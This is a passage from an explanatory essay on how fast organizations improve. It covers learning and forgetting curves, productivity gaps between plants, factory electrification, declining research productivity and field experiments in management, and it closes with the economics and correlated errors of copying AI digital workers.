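The 0.96 is an estimate from the data, and it implies that only 61 per cent of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end. Adding forgetting to the ordinary learning curve cut the sum of squared errors, a measure of how far the model misses the data, from 12.9 to 2.9. A further change to the model let experience with one version of the plane count only partly toward the other. An estimated 70 per cent or so of the production tasks overlapped, even though workers built both versions in the same plants.

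An organization can forget in this way when workers leave or change jobs, even if no individual forgets anything. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company often couldn't rehire workers it had laid off. The machinists' union contract made the turnover worse by requiring the company to fill openings from its existing staff where possible. Each move opened another job, so a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing posts.

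Forgetting also limits how much an organization can improve through practice at a constant rate of production. Suppose a factory with Lockheed's rate of forgetting builds two planes a month. Its experience levels off at 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 planes' worth, where it forgets as much each month as it learns. Building four a month would raise that limit to 100. On Benkard's estimates, doubling the factory's experience in this way would cut the labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent, but only once.

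It may also make firms wary of better methods. Industry executives told Benkard that disrupting production, even to make it more efficient, can set productivity back because it upsets workers' routines. Aircraft makers therefore keep their processes unchanged for as long as possible. This resembles the switching costs described earlier, except that the firm loses experience as well as output.

It is unclear how common such rapid forgetting is. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the Liberty shipyards retained about 75 per cent of their experience from one month to the next, which leaves only 3 per cent after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data on the same yards and found far lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. Thompson could account for changes in which ships the yards were building, which can look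 like forgetting if the new ships take more work. But forgetting can also be hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard points out that the same military production record could fit either a 20 per cent learning rate without forgetting or a 25 per cent rate with 5 per cent forgetting.

### Gaps between plants in the same industry

Plants that make the same thing differ greatly in how much they produce from similar inputs, which suggests that good methods spread slowly. The usual measure is total factor productivity, output divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average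 ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

Higher prices don't seem to explain the leading plants' advantage. Most of these studies measure output by revenue, so a cement works with no competitors nearby can look productive because its customers have to pay its prices. But Syverson notes that the gaps become larger when researchers count physical output, because efficient producers tend to charge less. Unmeasured differences in inputs are a more serious concern. If one plant's workers are more skilled but the data include only their hours, the extra skill will be counted as productivity.

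The gaps also last, though how long depends on what is tracked. In the studies that Syverson surveys, a plant that is 10 per cent ahead of its industry one year is on average 6 to 8 per cent ahead the next. At that rate, the lead would halve in about one and a half to three years, which is fairly quick compared with the life of a factory. Real leads probably last longer, because some plants only appear to be ahead through measurement error, and those apparent leads usually shrink the next year.

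Individual leaders may fall behind, but the productivity gap between the leaders and the middle of an industry has not been narrowing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024) compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles in 86 American manufacturing industries, so its ratios are smaller than those between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

| Average ratio of the 75th-percentile plant to the 25th | 1987 | 2021 |
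|---|---:|---:|
| Output per hour of labour | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Output per unit of all inputs | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against reading much into short-term movements, because the plants in the sample change. The averages also rise when larger plants are given more weight, so small plants alone don't explain the increase. The gaps between plants widened slightly over 34 years in which communication became much cheaper.

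Secrecy can keep a firm from learning from its rivals, but it shouldn't keep the firm's own plants from learning from each other. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed management practices at 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found that 40 per cent of the variation was between plants in the same firm. Differences in management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. Some plants may have good reasons to manage differently, because they make different products or employ different kinds of staff. But a firm with both a well-run plant and a badly run one has full access to the better methods and a strong reason to copy them. If it doesn't copy them, the cause is more likely to be tacit knowledge, missing complementary practices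 or local opposition than not knowing that better methods exist.

An industry with wide productivity gaps between firms can still be improving. In *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues explore the hypothesis that innovation first attracts new firms, which widen the gaps by experimenting with different methods, and that productivity rises once the unsuccessful ones close. Two industries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares are consistent with that account, though two are too few to establish a pattern. Between 1987 and 2021, output per unit of all inputs rose by 23 per cent among makers of drinks, which had some of the widest gaps, and by less than 2 per cent among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, which had some of the narrowest.

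On either account, the gaps are evidence against the premise that organizations have already made the improvements available to them. Some plants produce nearly twice as much as others in the same industry from the same inputs. If the weak plants could copy everything the strong ones do, their productivity would jump, but once they had caught up they would improve no faster than the leaders.

### The forty-year wait for electric factories

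A new technology can take decades to show its full value, even when it clearly works. Edison's first American power station started selling electricity in 1882. According to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and took roughly another two decades to pass half.

The factories of the time had been designed around steam. A large engine turned a long shaft that ran under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines below. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work. Factories often had several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine, and all the shafts kept turning even if only a few machines were in use.

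Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with one or more big electric motors and kept the existing shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, since managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. Motors and layout were complementary practices, and changing the layout cost more than adding the motors.

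David gives several reasons for the delay. Factory owners had little incentive to tear down buildings that still worked, so electrification went fastest in industries that were expanding and needed new plants. Electricity was expensive until power companies grew and cut their rates. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind of factory. Waiting was often sensible for an individual owner, even if the new design was clearly better.

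Manufacturing output per unit of all inputs grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that acceleration. But the end of the war, new limits on immigration, and other changes came in the same years, so the motors may have contributed less than the correlation suggests. Growth slowed again in the 1930s, as we would expect if the spurt ended once most factories had been rebuilt, although the Depression makes the cause hard to isolate.

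Electrification shows that a technology can speed up improvement across a whole sector after appearing to do little for decades. But it is not an example of self-sustaining acceleration, because electrified factories did not keep redesigning themselves faster and faster.

### Research that takes more and more people

Practice and copying can only take an industry as far as its best known methods. After that it needs new ones, and these have become more expensive to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), measured the cost by defining

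research productivity = rate of improvement ÷ number of researchers

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay would not look like more researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of roughly 35 per cent a year. Research productivity fell even though this growth rate held steady. By 2014 the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to achieve that growth as it had in 1971, so each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a fall of nearly 7 per cent a year. Across the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

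These results depend on measuring improvement in percentages. If we count how many transistors each researcher adds to a chip, the trend reverses. Chips had roughly 3 million times as many transistors after 43 years of doubling every two years, so a typical researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many as one in 1971. Both measures are valid, but percentages are more relevant here because higher rates and self-sustaining acceleration both refer to percentage growth. A stronger criticism is that some of the additional researchers worked on other things, such as making chips use less power. To the extent that they did, research productivity fell less than these results suggest.

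The semiconductor industry is an especially useful case because it uses its own product to improve that product: engineers have long designed and tested new chips on computers that run on earlier ones. This feedback loop is much more powerful than the one a software company gets from improving its issue tracker, and for decades each generation of computers was far faster than the last. Yet the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep its rate of improvement constant.

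The better tools may well have helped a lot, since without them the required number of researchers might have risen by much more than a factor of 18. However, they didn't fully offset the growing difficulty of the problems. In terms of the feedback factor, the chips helped produce further improvements, but the industry needed new people from outside to keep its pace.

### Do companies get worse as they grow?

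In the forum discussion, one commenter argued that organizations are a poor model for self-improving AI because they have severe diminishing returns. The commenter cited a 2010 article in *The New York Times Magazine* about the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West. They examined more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. West attributed this to bureaucracy, which he said eventually outweighs the efficiencies of size.

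This kind of relationship can be quite mild. If profit grew in proportion to the number of employees raised to the power 0.9, a company with ten times as many employees would make 7.9 times the profit, or about 21 per cent less per employee. The larger company could still do far more than the smaller one. West's book *Scale* (2017) later plotted the income and assets of nearly 29,000 American public companies against their number of employees. Individual companies were scattered widely around the trend.

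Profit per employee is also a doubtful measure of how well an organization works. A supermarket chain has many employees and thin margins, while an oil company or a patent-holding firm has few employees and wide margins. Comparing them shows more about their industries than about the effects of growth. Comparing large and small companies also doesn't show how any one company changes as it grows. A firm that takes on less profitable work after exhausting its best opportunities will have lower profit per employee, even if its methods are as good as ever.

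Studies that measure output instead of profit often find the opposite. Giuseppe Berlingieri, Sara Calligaris and Chiara Criscuolo, in *The Productivity-Wage Premium* (2018), found that larger manufacturing firms produce more per worker than smaller ones, though the connection is much weaker in services. This doesn't prove that size helps, because productive firms tend to grow, and large firms often have more equipment per worker. But it is hard to reconcile with a general law that organizations get worse as they get bigger.

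The magazine article also gave the average life of a modern corporation as 40 to 50 years, which the commenter took as a further sign of weakness. Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, West and Bettencourt later studied the lifespans of more than 25,000 public companies in North America in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015). Half of the companies disappeared from the record within about ten years of going public, and the risk of disappearing hardly depended on a company's age. That risk should have fallen with age if companies steadily gained an advantage over their rivals, or risen if bureaucracy steadily weakened them. However, many companies disappeared because another firm bought them, and their methods may have survived in the buyer.

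### Limits that come from people

Every organization in these records depended on people, so the records can't show how fast an organization would improve without them. Some of the limits would probably weaken without people. Lockheed lost experience when workers left or changed posts, whereas a program that has learned a task can be saved and copied. The car plant came closer to this kind of copying, because its equipment and procedures held much of what it had learned, and its second shift benefited immediately.

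Other limits have less to do with people. Owners kept steam-era factories because the buildings still worked, and an owner with an entirely automated staff would have had the same reason to keep them. Chip research may have become harder because researchers solved the easier problems first, which would also slow down a machine doing the research. Part of the decline may also have come from how long people take to learn a growing field and how hard it is to coordinate thousands of them. The semiconductor figures can't separate these explanations, because people have always done the industry's research.

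## Experiments and shocks that made organizations improve quickly

Historical records show how fast organizations improved, but seldom what had held them back, because many things changed at once. Studies of a single change can identify these obstacles better, especially if they include similar firms that went without the change. If a factory improves soon after it gets advice, a different pay scheme or a new owner, the change probably supplied something the factory had lacked, though other obstacles may remain.

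### Management advice in Indian weaving firms

In 2008, Nicholas Bloom and several other economists started a randomized trial at cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported the early results. Most of the same team went back to the firms in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018).

The trial covered 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms, which had an average of about 270 employees. Many plants collected information that nobody used. Before the trial, 93 per cent of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 per cent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them.

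Consultants spent a month at each plant in the trial, compared it with 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, and recommended changes. They then spent four more months at the treatment plants, but not the control plants, helping to carry out the changes.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before the trial | End of the first study | 2017 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
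| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Output at the treatment plants rose by 9.4 per cent relative to the control plants, and total factor productivity by 16.6 per cent, mostly because the plants scrapped less cloth, held less stock and kept their looms running longer. Bloom and colleagues estimated the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues business experiments, the consultants would normally have charged about $250,000. A plant that paid full price would have recovered the fee in about nine months.

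*Does Management Matter?* gives lack of information as the main reason the firms hadn't adopted these practices on their own. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, calls the evidence for this speculative in its summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Owners had often never heard of the rarer practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about the common ones but apparently doubted they would be profitable.

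The control plants also knew what the consultants recommended, yet they added only about a third as many practices as the treatment plants did. The directors of the treatment firms were sceptical at first, but the consultants often won them over by trying the easiest changes in one part of the factory. The directors extended the changes after seeing results. So part of what the owners lacked was evidence that a practice would work in their own factory, which a written recommendation couldn't give them.

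Once the directors were convinced, they copied the practices into their other plants, where the consultants had never worked. Adoption there rose by 17.5 percentage points in two years, compared with 12 points at the control plants. Few practices spread from one firm to another. Competition didn't force badly managed firms to close, apparently because better-managed firms had too little management time to expand and take their customers.

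By 2017 the treatment plants had lost 40 per cent of their original gain in practices, less than Bloom and colleagues had expected. Plants were more likely to drop a practice after the plant manager left, when the directors were busy, or if few other firms used it. The gap between the two groups' raw scores narrowed from 20 to 14 points, but after adjusting for the plants' starting scores, the researchers put it at about 20 points in both years.

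The treated firms also produced 35 per cent more per worker than the control firms in 2017. That figure is less reliable than the early ones because the team could afford only two months of data collection and had to infer labour productivity from simple indicators. According to a World Bank brief on the follow-up, the treated firms used more looms and fewer workers, but neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was also small. Only 17 of the 66 firms the researchers approached took part, and these volunteers may have been unusually open to advice.

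Some managers hope that a reform will start a cycle of continuous improvement, as people often say of Toyota. Each practice may make the next one easier to adopt; a firm that measures its defects, for example, can find their causes. The treated firms in India showed slight signs of this. They later hired more consultants on their own initiative and adopted better marketing practices, which the trial hadn't covered. But the plants dropped operating practices faster than they added new ones, so the initial gain in the 38 practices partly wore off.

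### Paying workers to accept a better tool

A firm can also have a better method and still not use it. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) worked with football makers clustered in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers there use a metal tool called a die to stamp a football's hexagonal and pentagonal panels out of sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a die that wasted less of each sheet and gave it to a random selection of firms.

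Almost every firm stood to gain from a new die that saved material, but after 15 months few were using it. Atkin and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers usually earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing by saving material, and the new die slowed them down at first. They resisted in various ways, including misinforming the owners about how useful the die was.

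Suppose a cutter earns $10 a day and the new die slows the work by a tenth for the first 25 working days. The cutter loses $25 in total. If the owner saves $7 a day on material, less than four days of savings would cover the cutter's loss. But an owner who hasn't seen the die work has to ask someone whether it is any good, most naturally the cutter.

In a second experiment, at some of the firms that already had the die, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer per firm a single payment of about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use the technology. The payment was small for the firm, and it significantly increased adoption. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that staff and manager ability, firm size and football quality did not explain which firms took up the die.

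The payment may have made up for the workers' lost earnings and also given the owner better information, since the workers had to demonstrate the die in front of the owner. Both explanations point to a conflict inside the firm, which a one-off payment was enough to settle in some firms. It is harder to explain why owners didn't make such an offer themselves. If they believed their workers' reports, they had no reason to. Even an owner with doubts might have hesitated to pay extra for a new tool, since workers could then expect the same for the next one.

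### Sales staff who didn't ask each other

Pay mattered less in an experiment on sharing know-how. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) studied call-centre staff at a sales firm, where some workers sold far more than others. Some staff had short, structured meetings with a randomly chosen colleague to discuss their sales techniques. Other pairs could earn a bonus by raising their joint sales. A third set of pairs had both the meetings and the bonus offer.

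Sandvik and colleagues found that workers in the meetings increased their sales by more than 15 per cent on average, and that the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Those who met a high-performing colleague gained the most, as we would expect if they were learning. The joint bonus raised sales while it was on offer but not afterward. Meetings with the bonus achieved little more than meetings alone.

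These workers already had strong pay incentives to sell more, and useful advice was available a few desks away, but many hadn't asked for it. In the experiment, the problem lay mainly with the people who needed advice. A new employee, for example, may not know who to approach or may worry about looking incompetent. Giving these workers a structured occasion to ask was enough.

The result comes from one firm, and sales revenue is an imperfect measure of what an organization can do. Some of the additional customers might otherwise have bought from a competitor, in which case their purchases helped the firm but not the economy. The gains are also limited, because once average sellers have learned what the best ones know, further meetings can pass on only new discoveries.

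In Sialkot, workers lost money by adopting the better method, while call centre staff stood to gain from better methods and mainly needed to hear about them. Financial incentives therefore had a lasting effect only in Sialkot. An owner who tried bonuses at the call centre and saw sales return to normal afterward might have wrongly concluded that the staff couldn't improve.

### Iron ore mines that faced closure

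In *What Determines Productivity?*, Schmitz (2005) studied iron ore mines around the Great Lakes. For nearly a century, these mines had no outside competition in supplying the region's steelmakers, because ore is cheap to dig but expensive to ship. In 1994, a ton of Brazilian ore pellets sold for $38.03 in Europe, and shipping it to Chicago cost $17.85 more than shipping it to Europe. Brazilian producers would therefore have preferred to sell in Chicago only if the price there had been above $55.88.

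This protection weakened in the early 1980s, when steel production in Europe and North America collapsed and the price of ore fell with it. Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20 per cent more than local ones in Chicago in the late 1970s, but over 20 per cent less a few years later. Minnesota's pellet output fell by about half between 1980 and 1982, and owners temporarily closed every pellet mine in the state while they considered whether to close each one permanently.

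Labour productivity hardly changed in the 1970s, then doubled within a few years in both the United States and Canada. The Canadian data also allow an estimate of total factor productivity.

| Year | Output per hour, Minnesota pellet mines (1980 = 100) | Output per unit of all inputs, Canadian mines (1981 = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1981 | 110 | 100 |
| 1983 | 114 | 86 |
| 1985 | 168 | 100 |
| 1987 | 222 | 134 |
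| 1989 | 202 | 148 |
| 1991 | 187 | 140 |
| 1993 | 204 | 150 |
| 1995 | 220 | 151 |

Schmitz argues that most of the gain came from changes in who was allowed to do what. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to set up or maintain their own machines or make simple repairs. They had to call the repair staff, whom the rules divided into nearly 30 job categories. A welder who found a pipe in the way had to wait for a pipefitter, even if the welder could have moved it.

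Rules like these waste machine time and fuel as well as labour. If an operator could fix a fault in five minutes but has to wait 40 minutes for someone else, the machine produces nothing during the wait. Other machines may keep running, and the furnaces that bake the pellets stay at about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit (1,650 degrees Celsius). Relaxing the rules therefore let the mines use fewer workers, get more from their equipment and burn less fuel per ton. At Minntac, Minnesota's largest mine, the repair staff's share of working hours fell from over half to about 28 per cent. Total employment there halved, but output returned to its pre-crisis level.

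Schmitz also checked the usual explanations for a rise in productivity. Closing the weak mines never accounted for more than 7 per cent of the gain in Minnesota. The surviving mines had no major new technology and invested unusually little in equipment. The skill of the Canadian workforce, judged by age and education, hardly changed. American steelmakers introduced far more new technology in the 1980s, but their labour productivity rose 63 per cent, compared with 103 per cent in iron ore.

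Nobody randomly assigned the crisis, so the evidence depends on comparisons like these. The Minneapolis Fed's *mining for missing links* describes another, a study by José Galdón-Sánchez and Schmitz in which productivity rose most in countries whose mines came under pressure. Brazil's mines faced little competition and did not improve. Within Minnesota, the Reserve mine closed and reopened without a union in 1990, so it could probably change its rules the most. Its labour productivity soon reached four times the 1980 level, while no other mine in the state exceeded three times.

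Like the refinery that burned off its butane, the mines had known how to make these changes all along. Schmitz suggests that they delayed because the groups involved couldn't agree on how to share the savings, or didn't trust each other to honour an agreement. Local towns might also have taxed part of the gains away. A simpler explanation is that miners enjoyed the idle time and were strong enough to keep it. Schmitz thinks this is mostly wrong, because the rules left expensive machinery idle too, and everyone could have shared the money saved by running it.

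The threat of closure made the old arrangement worthless to everyone involved. Many miners changed their habits voluntarily, and unions accepted new contracts. But many workers lost their jobs, and those who stayed took large pay cuts.

### The same equipment under new owners

The Robe River iron ore mine in Australia improved quickly without a crisis. New owners replaced the senior managers and announced on 31 July 1986 that the old work rules were over. The union's leaders and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for a while, but the new managers got most of what they wanted within a few months. According to Schmitz, production rose by about 75 per cent and labour productivity tripled over the following five years. These figures imply that total working hours fell by roughly 40 per cent.

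Other Australian mines kept their rules for many more years, so the change at Robe River probably didn't come from something that affected the whole industry. Foreign competition was therefore not necessary for this kind of improvement. The new owners had no part in the old agreements and were willing to lose months of output to end them. But Robe River is only one mine, and much of the detail about what changed comes from the manager who led the fight.

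Changes of ownership can also bring in knowledge. *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability* (Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues, 2015) studied Japanese cotton mills around the start of the twentieth century, using yearly records for each plant from 1899 onward. Before they were bought, the acquired mills were on average as productive when running as the buyers' own mills, but they made much less profit because they held too much stock and left more of their capacity unused. Their managers were also worse at dealing with uncertain demand. After a more profitable firm took over, the mills held less stock and used more of their capacity, which raised both productivity and profit.

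Suppose two mills can each spin 100 bales a day, but one runs 300 days a year and the other only 240 because its managers misjudge orders. An engineer who timed the machines would find no difference between the mills. If the first firm buys the second mill and runs it 300 days a year, that mill's output rises by 25 per cent with the same machines. The firm can make this gain only once, because few days of the year are left beyond 300.

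The gains at acquired mills suggest that some managers' skill in planning for demand carried over to factories they hadn't built. But buyers look for mills they think they can improve, so the gains don't show what would happen if better managers took over randomly chosen mills.

### Fifteen years of gains in Italy

Most of these improvements came quickly and then levelled off or faded. Italy after the Second World War may be an exception. Between 1952 and 1958, as part of the Marshall Plan, the United States took Italian managers to see how American firms worked and helped Italian firms buy advanced American machines. An unexpected budget cut then excluded some of the firms that had applied, and *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) uses them as the comparison group.

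Giorcelli started with 6,065 eligible firms in five pilot regions and followed firms for twenty years. Those that sent managers to America kept improving relative to the comparison group for at least fifteen years after the programme. Firms that got machines also did better, but their gains levelled off. Each kind of help increased the benefit of the other.

The comparison is fairly convincing because both groups wanted the same help, and the comparison firms missed out for a reason that had little to do with them. Comparing training with machines is less reliable because the firms chose which to apply for. A firm that sent its managers abroad might have been more interested in changing its methods than one that asked for a loom.

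Of all these studies, Giorcelli's comes closest to finding a higher rate of improvement. But a lead that grows for fifteen years can also be a one-time jump that arrives slowly. Suppose training will eventually make a firm 50 per cent more productive than an untrained firm, and each year the firm achieves a tenth of the gain that remains. Its lead is 20 per cent after five years, 33 per cent after ten and 40 per cent after fifteen. If a second firm instead grows 2.3 per cent faster than the untrained one every year, its lead is 12, 26 and then 41 per cent. The leads are almost identical in year fifteen, but the first firm has only 10 points left to gain, while the second firm's lead could keep growing indefinitely. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether the lead was growing by less each year.

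It is also unclear why the effects of American training lasted in Italy when much of what the consultants taught in India did not. The Italian managers learned the methods themselves and could take them back to their firms, while in India the consultants left after a few months. Italy's economy was also growing fast, which gave managers more chances to use what they had learned. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

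### Which gains kept growing

| Setting | Obstacle that the change reduced | Course of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Indian weaving firms | Knowledge, and help in applying it | Within a year; the plants later dropped some practices |
| Pakistani football makers | Workers' incentives | More firms adopted the die after the payment |
| Call-centre sales staff | Sharing of know-how | During the experiment; lasted at least 20 more weeks |
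| North American iron ore | Lack of competition | Labour productivity doubled in about seven years, then stayed flat |
| Robe River | Control over work rules | Labour productivity tripled in about five years |
| Japanese cotton mills | Control, and skill in managing demand | Stock fell and use of capacity rose after the purchase |
| Italian firms, managers trained | Knowledge of management | Lead grew for at least fifteen years |

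The sizes of these gains are hard to compare because the doubling in iron ore is in output per hour, while the 17 per cent rise in Indian weaving is in total factor productivity. Iron ore's lead is smaller when we count all inputs. On that measure, the peak gain at the Canadian mines in the 1980s was 48 per cent and took eight years, while the Indian plants gained their 17 per cent in one year.

The obstacles to improvement differed. The weavers lacked knowledge and the confidence to use it, while the miners had the knowledge but couldn't agree to apply it. A single remedy for all of them, such as training, would have achieved little at the mines.

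None of the cases shows self-sustaining acceleration. In the longest series, Minnesota's labour productivity was no higher in 1995 than in 1987. The Indian plants used fewer of the 38 practices over time. The Italian firms' lead grew, but a lead can grow without the growth rate rising, and expanding firms also take on workers and equipment. The football and call-centre experiments weren't designed to detect acceleration, so they provide little evidence against it.

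We would also expect one-time jumps here, because most of the changes removed a particular kind of waste, and a firm can't remove the same waste twice. Shorter waits for repairs, for example, help a firm find its next improvement only by leaving more time and money to look for it. The closest example of one improvement leading to others is the treated Indian firms' later use of consultants, but this effect was too weak to stop their older practices from slipping.

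### Catching up and moving the frontier

Most of these firms were catching up to the frontier, meaning the best methods that anyone currently uses. The Indian plants adopted practices that were ordinary elsewhere, and the Italian managers went to America to see methods that already worked there. Copying can be much faster than inventing, so we can infer little about how fast a leading firm could improve from how fast a lagging one does.

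Catching up also slows by itself. Suppose the frontier advances 2 per cent a year, and a firm that starts at half the frontier's productivity closes 30 per cent of its relative gap each year.

| Year | Firm's productivity as a share of the frontier | Firm's growth that year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65% | 33% |
| 2 | 76% | 18% |
| 3 | 83% | 12% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 3% |

If we ignore the frontier's own progress, this firm nearly doubles its productivity in five years, but its growth rate falls from the start and ends up close to the 2 per cent that the leaders achieve. Someone who saw only the first year might think that the firm had found a way to improve itself explosively.

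The objection is strongest for knowledge. A firm at the frontier has nobody better to copy, so instead of sending its managers to America it has to do research, which has required more and more people. The objection is weaker for incentives and control. The football makers had a die that no other firm in the world had used, and they didn't use it because of how they paid their workers. The iron ore mines improved when they stopped enforcing rules that had kept them from doing what their own staff already could, not by copying a foreign rival. A leading firm can have a pay scheme or job categories that are just as harmful, and its average employees can go without ever talking to its best ones.

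So frontier firms could probably make some sudden improvements too, though nobody can infer how large these would be from firms that volunteered for help or faced closure. Removing conflicts over adoption could also raise a leading firm's rate of improvement by shortening the time between new methods. Suppose a firm needs nine months to develop a method and 15 months to get its staff to use it, and can't start on the next method until the last one is in use. It adopts a new method every two years. If better incentives cut adoption to three months, it could do so every year, doubling its rate of improvement. To double the rate again, it would have to shorten development as well, since that alone takes nine months.

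## What being digital would change

The firm in the last example needed nine months to develop a method and another 15 to get its staff to use it. If the staff were software, the firm could install the method everywhere in an afternoon and adopt a new one every nine months instead of every two years. Whether it could also shorten the nine months depends on what the developers do in that time. Writing code could go much faster, but a crop trial would still take a growing season.

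A digital worker is an AI program that does the tasks of a job in place of a person. Current ones can do many tasks but can't fully replace most employees. A participant in the forum discussion argued that people are hard to improve because so little of what they do can be edited directly. A programmer who has to check every database query for malicious input will eventually forget, while a program corrected to do this checks every time. Two people need about twice as much total time as one to learn the same code, because neither can copy their knowledge to the other.

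*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* applies the same reasoning to history. Farming, science and computers all brought gains without giving anyone a bigger brain or faster neurons, so past growth may be a poor guide to a system that can use its gains to get both. This is a reason to expect a break from the historical pattern, though we can't infer from it how large the break would be.

| Bottleneck | Digital feature that loosens it | What still limits |
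|---|---|---|
| Training each new worker | Copying a trained one | Computing power; errors that all copies share |
| Slow human work | Running faster, day and night | Steps that wait for people or physical processes |
| Reforms that are risky to try | Testing on a copy, then undoing | How closely the test resembles real work |
| Know-how that stays with one person or site | Pooling what many copies learn | Choosing the right lessons and retraining |
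| Staff who would lose by a change | Workers without wages or careers | Conflicting targets; owners who can't check the work |
| Fixed human abilities | Self-modification | Checking that a change helps and leaves the goal intact |

### Copying one specialist 1,000 times

Suppose a bank needs 1,000 more specialists to maintain its payment software. Training a person takes two years and costs $200,000, mostly in pay. Training the first digital specialist costs $20 million, because the bank has to collect examples of the work, adapt a model to them and test it. These figures are invented, but in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla give a rough estimate of what the work costs after training. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on a software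 task that takes a person an hour. That cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a programmer.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training the first | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| Training the other 999 | $199.8 million | almost nothing |
| A year's work, 2,000 hours each | $100–200 million | $2–20 million |

The copies are cheaper to train if the bank needs more than 100 specialists. If it needs only 20, training people costs $4 million, while training the digital specialist still costs $20 million. The savings on later work would take four to ten years to make up the difference. Copying therefore favours large organizations and common jobs, at least until training the first specialist gets cheaper.

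The computing bill depends on how much work the copies do, so an idle copy costs almost nothing. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The plunging price of thought*, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026). At that pace, the bank's $2–20 million would become $0.15–1.5 million a year later. AI developers' bills haven't shrunk, however. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

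One bank's 1,000 copies would use little of the available computing hardware. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million digital workers on the tasks that AI could do. Their range runs from 400,000 to 300 million, mainly because it is unclear how many tokens equal a day of human work.

The table leaves out checking. If a person spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of digital work, 2 million hours of work require 200,000 hours of checking. That would take 100 full-time specialists, who cost another $10–20 million a year and whom the bank has to train the slow way.

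Copies also share their misunderstandings. Suppose any specialist has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new payment rule. If 1,000 people learn the rule separately, about 50 will get it wrong, and a colleague may well notice. With 1,000 copies, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistaken specialists is 50 in both cases, but the copies would all misread about one rule in twenty, and the bank would then make the same mistake everywhere.

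A second opinion from a copy is worth less for the same reason. If two people each err on 5 per cent of cases, independently, both are wrong on only 0.25 per cent. If a digital specialist errs equally often, but half of its errors recur in every copy, two copies are both wrong on about 2.6 per cent. Copies of a language model do make different slips, because they usually choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't correct what they all learned wrongly.

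Shared habits of thought matter in research too. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that putting thousands of similar agents on one problem will bring diminishing returns, because they draw on the same range of solutions. Ten copies that all try the same approach are hardly more likely to succeed than one, unlike the ten independent research teams in the earlier example. An organization can get around this by training several different specialists, but then it pays for training several times. But once someone finds an error that the copies share, the bank can correct all 1,000 of them on the same day.

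### Speed, trials and shared experience

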